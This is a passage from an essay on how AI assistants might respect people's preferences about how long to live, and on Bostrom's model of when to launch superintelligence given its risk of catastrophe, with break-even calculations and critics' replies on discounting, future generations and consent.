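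They also doubt that people can always rank their options. Ruth might think that neither 90 years with her present character nor 150 years of gradual change is better, but not think them equally good. An AI that gave each option a number would have to rank them or call them equal. An AI could instead leave them unranked and still rule out anything she considers worse than both, such as dying at 60.

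A good assistant would presumably tell Ruth about treatments, record her reasons and leave the choice to her, without needing to know what an ideal Ruth would say. But people who agree on this could still disagree about whether a good assistant would recommend antibiotics for her at 82. A negotiated standard would give the AI a rule to follow and make clear who was responsible for it, though the rule could still be wrong.

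Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a list of preferences records what people choose but not why. They think that correcting preferences for ignorance doesn't solve this, because somebody has to decide what counts as full information, and that can't be worked out from the preferences. They want AI systems to use "thick models of value", which represent people's reasons and how they fit together. One such model represents a value by what a person pays attention to when she makes a meaningful choice, excluding anything that matters only as a means to something else. If a user says she wants to live healthily, the assistant might find that she cares about vitality and joy in being active, not about maximising her lifespan.

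An assistant of this kind would ask Ruth why she wanted to live to 90. If she wanted to keep gardening and see her granddaughter grow up, the assistant could judge a new treatment by whether it helped her do those things. It could also notice that 90 was too low if her granddaughter was born later than she expected. Her number would change while her reasons stayed the same, which fits Eneslätt and colleagues' finding that people's values changed less than the priorities they picked.

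Edelman and colleagues describe an early test of this approach. A chatbot interviewed Americans about what mattered to them in difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants then judged which values would make someone wiser in that situation. In a representative sample, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is encouraging, but people can think a process is fair even if it misunderstands them. The chatbot might also suggest a reason that Ruth accepts because it sounds better than her own, so she should be able to read and correct what the chatbot records.

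*Constructive Alignment* would let an assistant pursue its best estimate of Ruth's well-being, within limits on how it changed her. Besides respecting the limits already described on inner conflict and later dissatisfaction, the assistant must not increase her factual errors and must keep its influence on her preferences within a budget. The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open. It could therefore correct her beliefs about healthy ageing but should be wary of steering her towards an irreversible decision.

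The budget can conflict with the duty to inform because it adds up, over time, how far her preferences are from where they would have been under some baseline. Suppose we measure this distance in years of desired lifespan. If accurate information moves her from 90 to 95 and she keeps that view for forty years, the total is 200. If a misleading advertisement moves her by twenty years but she forgets the advertisement after three, the total is only 60. A separate limit on how far the assistant may move her at any one time might catch the advertisement, but the budget would still count the lasting benefit of accurate information as the greater influence.

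Much depends on the baseline, which the paper allows to differ between settings. In education, for example, it could be a human tutor. If Ruth's baseline were a conscientious doctor who would have told her the same facts, the assistant could inform her without using any of its budget. But developers would then have to decide what a conscientious doctor would say, so they would again need the kind of standard that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose.

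Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, criticise training that relies on what users like in the moment. Ruth may rate a comforting reply highly even if a series of such replies makes her less willing to discuss her care with her family. The researchers want developers to study effects over months and years, using methods such as diaries and repeated surveys, and to use the results in training. An assistant trained this way might remind Ruth to talk to her daughter, even if Ruth would rather keep talking to the assistant.

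They don't want to replace momentary preferences with one fixed idea of welfare, because people and cultures disagree about what a good life is and an assistant could easily become paternalistic. They also warn that companies trying to make recommender systems serve users' long-term interests often measured success by whether people kept using the product. By that measure, Ruth's death would count against her assistant regardless of how she felt about dying, and the company would profit from keeping her alive.

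Denton and colleagues would require developers to state whose welfare they are promoting, by which values and over what period. For Ruth at 45, that period might be fifty years or more, and a conversation that makes her think hard about ventilators could be well worth the discomfort. If she has a week to live and her affairs are in order, comfort tonight may serve her best.

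## A model of AI timing that depends on how long people want to live

How long people want to live also matters for deciding when to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. It might cure ageing, or it might kill everyone, so the risk worth taking depends partly on how much people would value the extra years.

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate when launching superintelligence would be best for the people now alive. He leaves out anyone who might be born later and exotic possibilities such as our living in a simulation. About 170,000 people already die every day, and he argues that, on these terms, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

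### How the model reaches 97%

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes the average person has 40 years left to live, which is roughly the world's life expectancy (73) minus its median age (just over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

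Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that it would be highly misleading to read the result as calling a 97% risk acceptable, because it shows only the conditions under which life expectancy goes up. He also says he picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point. The calculation ignores the option of waiting and gives a person's thousandth year as much weight as her next one. His later models change both assumptions.

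### Waiting, discounting and better lives

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. Bostrom shows that life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place after t years, where:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying if the launch hasn't happened yet (1/40, or 2.5%), and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105 and the best delay is about eight months.

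He then adds three refinements. The first discounts the future by 3% a year, so an expected 1,400 years count for only about 33 and an expected 40 years for about 18. The second makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life now. The third makes the value of x years proportional to x^0.74, so each added year is worth less than the one before. Without discounting, a life 35 times as long would be worth about 14 times as much.

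Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above. The delays come from Bostrom's tables and assume the risk falls by a tenth each year. The second column applies his formulas to a risk that never falls.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
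| 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Added years have diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting alone cuts the highest risk worth taking from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure is so high mainly because the simple model gives full weight to centuries far beyond what anyone can imagine.

Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, and then to slow down again. In one of his scenarios, the system is available today with a 50% risk of catastrophe. On his assumptions, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and still leaves a risk of about 26% at launch. His summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then perhaps pause before full deployment. He cautions that his analysis does not by itself support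 any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The model probably exaggerates the harm of waiting. A constant 2.5% yearly chance of dying gives the right average lifespan, but most people die late in life. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. With 0.8% in place of 2.5%, his formula gives a best delay of about eleven years instead of eight months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Still, under his other assumptions, the best delay is more likely to be years than months.

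### What changes if someone wants to live to 91

All these models assume that another year of life always has some value. Many people say they would not want to live much past 90, so we calculate what happens if they mean it. This calculation is ours, not Bostrom's.

Suppose a 50-year-old woman can expect to live 30 more years without superintelligence. She wants to live to 91, the average answer in Pew's 2025 survey, and places no value on any year after that. A successful launch would give her 41 years that she wants instead of 30. She breaks even when the risk is 1 − 30/41, or about 27%. In general, the break-even risk is 1 − L/(D − a), where a is her age, L is her expected remaining years without superintelligence, and D is her desired lifespan.

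| Age she wants to reach | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0% |
| 85 | 14% |
| 91 | 27% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 120 | 57% |
| 150 | 70% |
| No limit (1,400 more years on average) | 98% |

Ordinary changes of mind make a large difference to the break-even risk. When Lang and Rupprecht questioned the same Germans four years apart, those who gave a new age had moved by about eight years on average. This woman's break-even risk would fall to 9% if she said 83 instead of 91, and rise to 39% if she said 99.

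Whether the question guarantees good health matters even more. Pew's respondents named an age without any promise about their health, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence would make people young again. The model should therefore use the answer she would give if her health were guaranteed. If she then said 120, as Ruth did, her break-even risk would be 57%. But most people in the Singapore survey chose 90 or less even with guaranteed health, and an answer of 90 would make her break-even risk 25%.

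Her break-even risk also depends on whether 91 is really a limit. If each year after 91 were worth 1% as much to her as a year before it, her break-even risk would rise from 27% to 45%, because there could be so many of these years. If each were worth 10% as much, it would rise to 83%. Pew's 2013 survey showed that some people who name an age of 100 or less would still want treatments to live to 120, and 27% is too low for people like them.

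The calculation is simplified in other ways. It doesn't discount the future, and it assumes that life after the launch would be no better than life now. If that later life were twice as good, her break-even risk would be 63%. The calculation counts a failed launch as death and nothing worse, although some of Bostrom's critics fear that people could end up in permanent servitude. It leaves out both her chance of living past 91 without superintelligence and her chance of dying sooner with it, though these errors are small and in opposite directions. It also leaves out what she wants for other people.

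If the risk is below break-even, launching now is better for her than never launching, but waiting may be better still. Suppose the risk is 20% now and will be 18% in a year, and she has a 0.5% chance of dying before then. By waiting, she gains about 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 years and loses about 0.005 × 33 = 0.2 years, so she does better to wait.

A limit on desired lifespan can also change who has most to gain. Bostrom argues that old people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they may not live to see a later one. If neither person had a limit, an 80-year-old who expects nine more years would accept slightly more risk than the 50-year-old (99% instead of 98%). But an 80-year-old who wants to reach 91 breaks even at a risk of 1 − 9/11, or 18%, which is lower than the 50-year-old's 27% with a limit.

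### Whether a life can be full at seventy

Bostrom discusses a similar limit, the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. He accepts that this view would make the best launch date significantly later, because success would be worth less and young people, who have not yet reached 70, would have more to lose from a disaster.

He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the circumstances that usually come with it, such as illness, pain, loneliness and dependence. If people regained their health, and their friends and families lived on with them, he sees no reason why more years would stop being valuable to someone just because she has already lived seventy.

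If he is right, a guarantee of good health should remove most of the low answers. In Donner's American samples, it removed only some of them, and the Singapore answers stayed low.

Bostrom could reply that respondents in these surveys were guaranteed their own health but not the survival of the people they love. Someone may name a low age just because she expects to outlive everyone she loves. Researchers could test this by also guaranteeing the health of respondents' families and friends. He could also say that people have adapted to the lifespans they see around them, though that would not prove their preferences wrong. Some reasons for accepting a limit, such as wanting to make room for a new generation, are unrelated to frailty or loneliness. Present-day ageing probably explains many of the low answers, but not enough of them to justify assuming that everybody would want to live 1,400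 years.

Bostrom also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would have given up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Survivors were willing to give up even less a year later. This is good evidence that old and ill people value their remaining time, and it counts heavily against the claim that life after 70 is worth little to the people living it. But the patients were considering only a single year, and, as with Nagel's weekly choice, someone can want the next year very much without wanting hundreds more.

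One commenter asked which version of the model applies if people place no value on a much longer life. Under Bostrom's formula, the answer depends on how much a successful launch would improve the quality of life. If it made life no longer and no better, no risk would be worth taking. If it made life twice as good but no longer, launching would break even at a risk of 50%. People who want an ordinary lifespan could therefore still have a reason to gamble if they believed those years would be much better.

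### Leaving out future generations

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* took place. He objects to counting only people who already exist, which he compares to planning for someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't care how many others he kills. He also says the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to risk everything for a remote chance of immortality. By Bostrom's simplest arithmetic, they should have taken any gamble with more than a 3% chance of giving them 1,400-year lives, even if failure meant that none of us were ever born.

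Bostrom replies that he regards this standpoint as only one part of a more complex ethical view, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He adds that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepts that governments favour the living, but says this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

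Even a modest concern for later generations makes the preferred wait much longer. Another commenter reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait about 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), similarly finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

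### Wishes that a count of good years leaves out

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a different objection in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Even people alive today want things that quality-adjusted life-years don't measure. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand.

Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes. He thinks concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. Most people already rely on devices they can't explain, and AI might make the world easier to understand. He had planned a separate analysis of extinction to cover the wish that the world should not end, but says he may never write it.

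The first reply works only for love between people who already exist. If a woman hopes for grandchildren, or wants her language and her town to outlive her, that hope gives her no matching reason to favour an earlier launch. If she also wants to die at 91 so that younger people can take her place, a disaster would defeat that purpose. Even 27% could be far too high for her.

### Other ways to live longer

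Several critics say that Bostrom ignores safer routes to a long life. One commenter, quetzal_rainbow, notes that much the same argument would support cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If cryonics fails, only people who were already dead lose anything.

Bostrom answers that progress in cryonics or in medicine against ageing would be a good reason to launch later. But he notes that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, and that research on ageing has been slow. He also models a case where people's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old before launch. In the scenario with a 50% initial risk, the best pause then rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 if people discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so it's hard to know how much weight these longer pauses deserve.

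Ordinary medical progress matters far more to people who want a limited lifespan. If better medicine gave the 50-year-old 38 more years instead of 30, and she still wanted to reach 91, her break-even risk would fall from 27% to 7%. If she wanted to live without limit, it would still be 97%.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone

Nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and proposes the consent of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. Kulveit similarly complains that Bostrom's paper lets a planner, instead of the patient, decide when the surgery happens.

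Bostrom replies that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the risks, and that we can study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide on it. Both points are fair, but his model has to combine the interests of billions of people, and the method of combining them can determine the answer.

Suppose three 50-year-olds each expect to live 30 more years. One wants to reach 91, another wants to reach 120, and the third wants to live without limit.

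| How the group decides | Highest risk it would accept |
|---|---|
| Everyone must gain | 27% |
| A majority must gain | 57% |
| The total number of wanted years must rise | 94% |

Adding up the years each person wants is closest to Bostrom's method, and it gives the person who wants 1,400 years far more influence than the other two combined. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that if only total life expectancy matters, killing 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years is no worse than taking a 97% risk that everyone dies. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes.

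A collective decision would draw on more stable preferences than a decision for one person, because individual changes of mind tend to cancel out in an average, as they did in Lang and Rupprecht's German sample. But averaging doesn't correct for a question that leaves out health, because the omission shifts most people's answers in the same direction.

How long someone wants to live also doesn't show how much risk they would accept to live that long. Haggstrom expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. That is a guess, but if he is right, someone who wants to reach 120 in good health could still refuse a gamble that the formula would accept at any risk up to 57%. Bostrom notes that what people say may differ from what is best for them, because they may hold different beliefs about the risk, care about other people or misunderstand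 their own interests. Only in the last case would they be mistaken about what they want, and the remedy would still be to explain the choice and ask them again. Haggstrom considers it paternalism to override people's answers on the grounds that they are confused. Anyone who wants to use people's preferences to justify a launch should therefore ask them about the launch itself, including the chance that it kills everyone, what would happen to their families, and how much safer it would be to wait.
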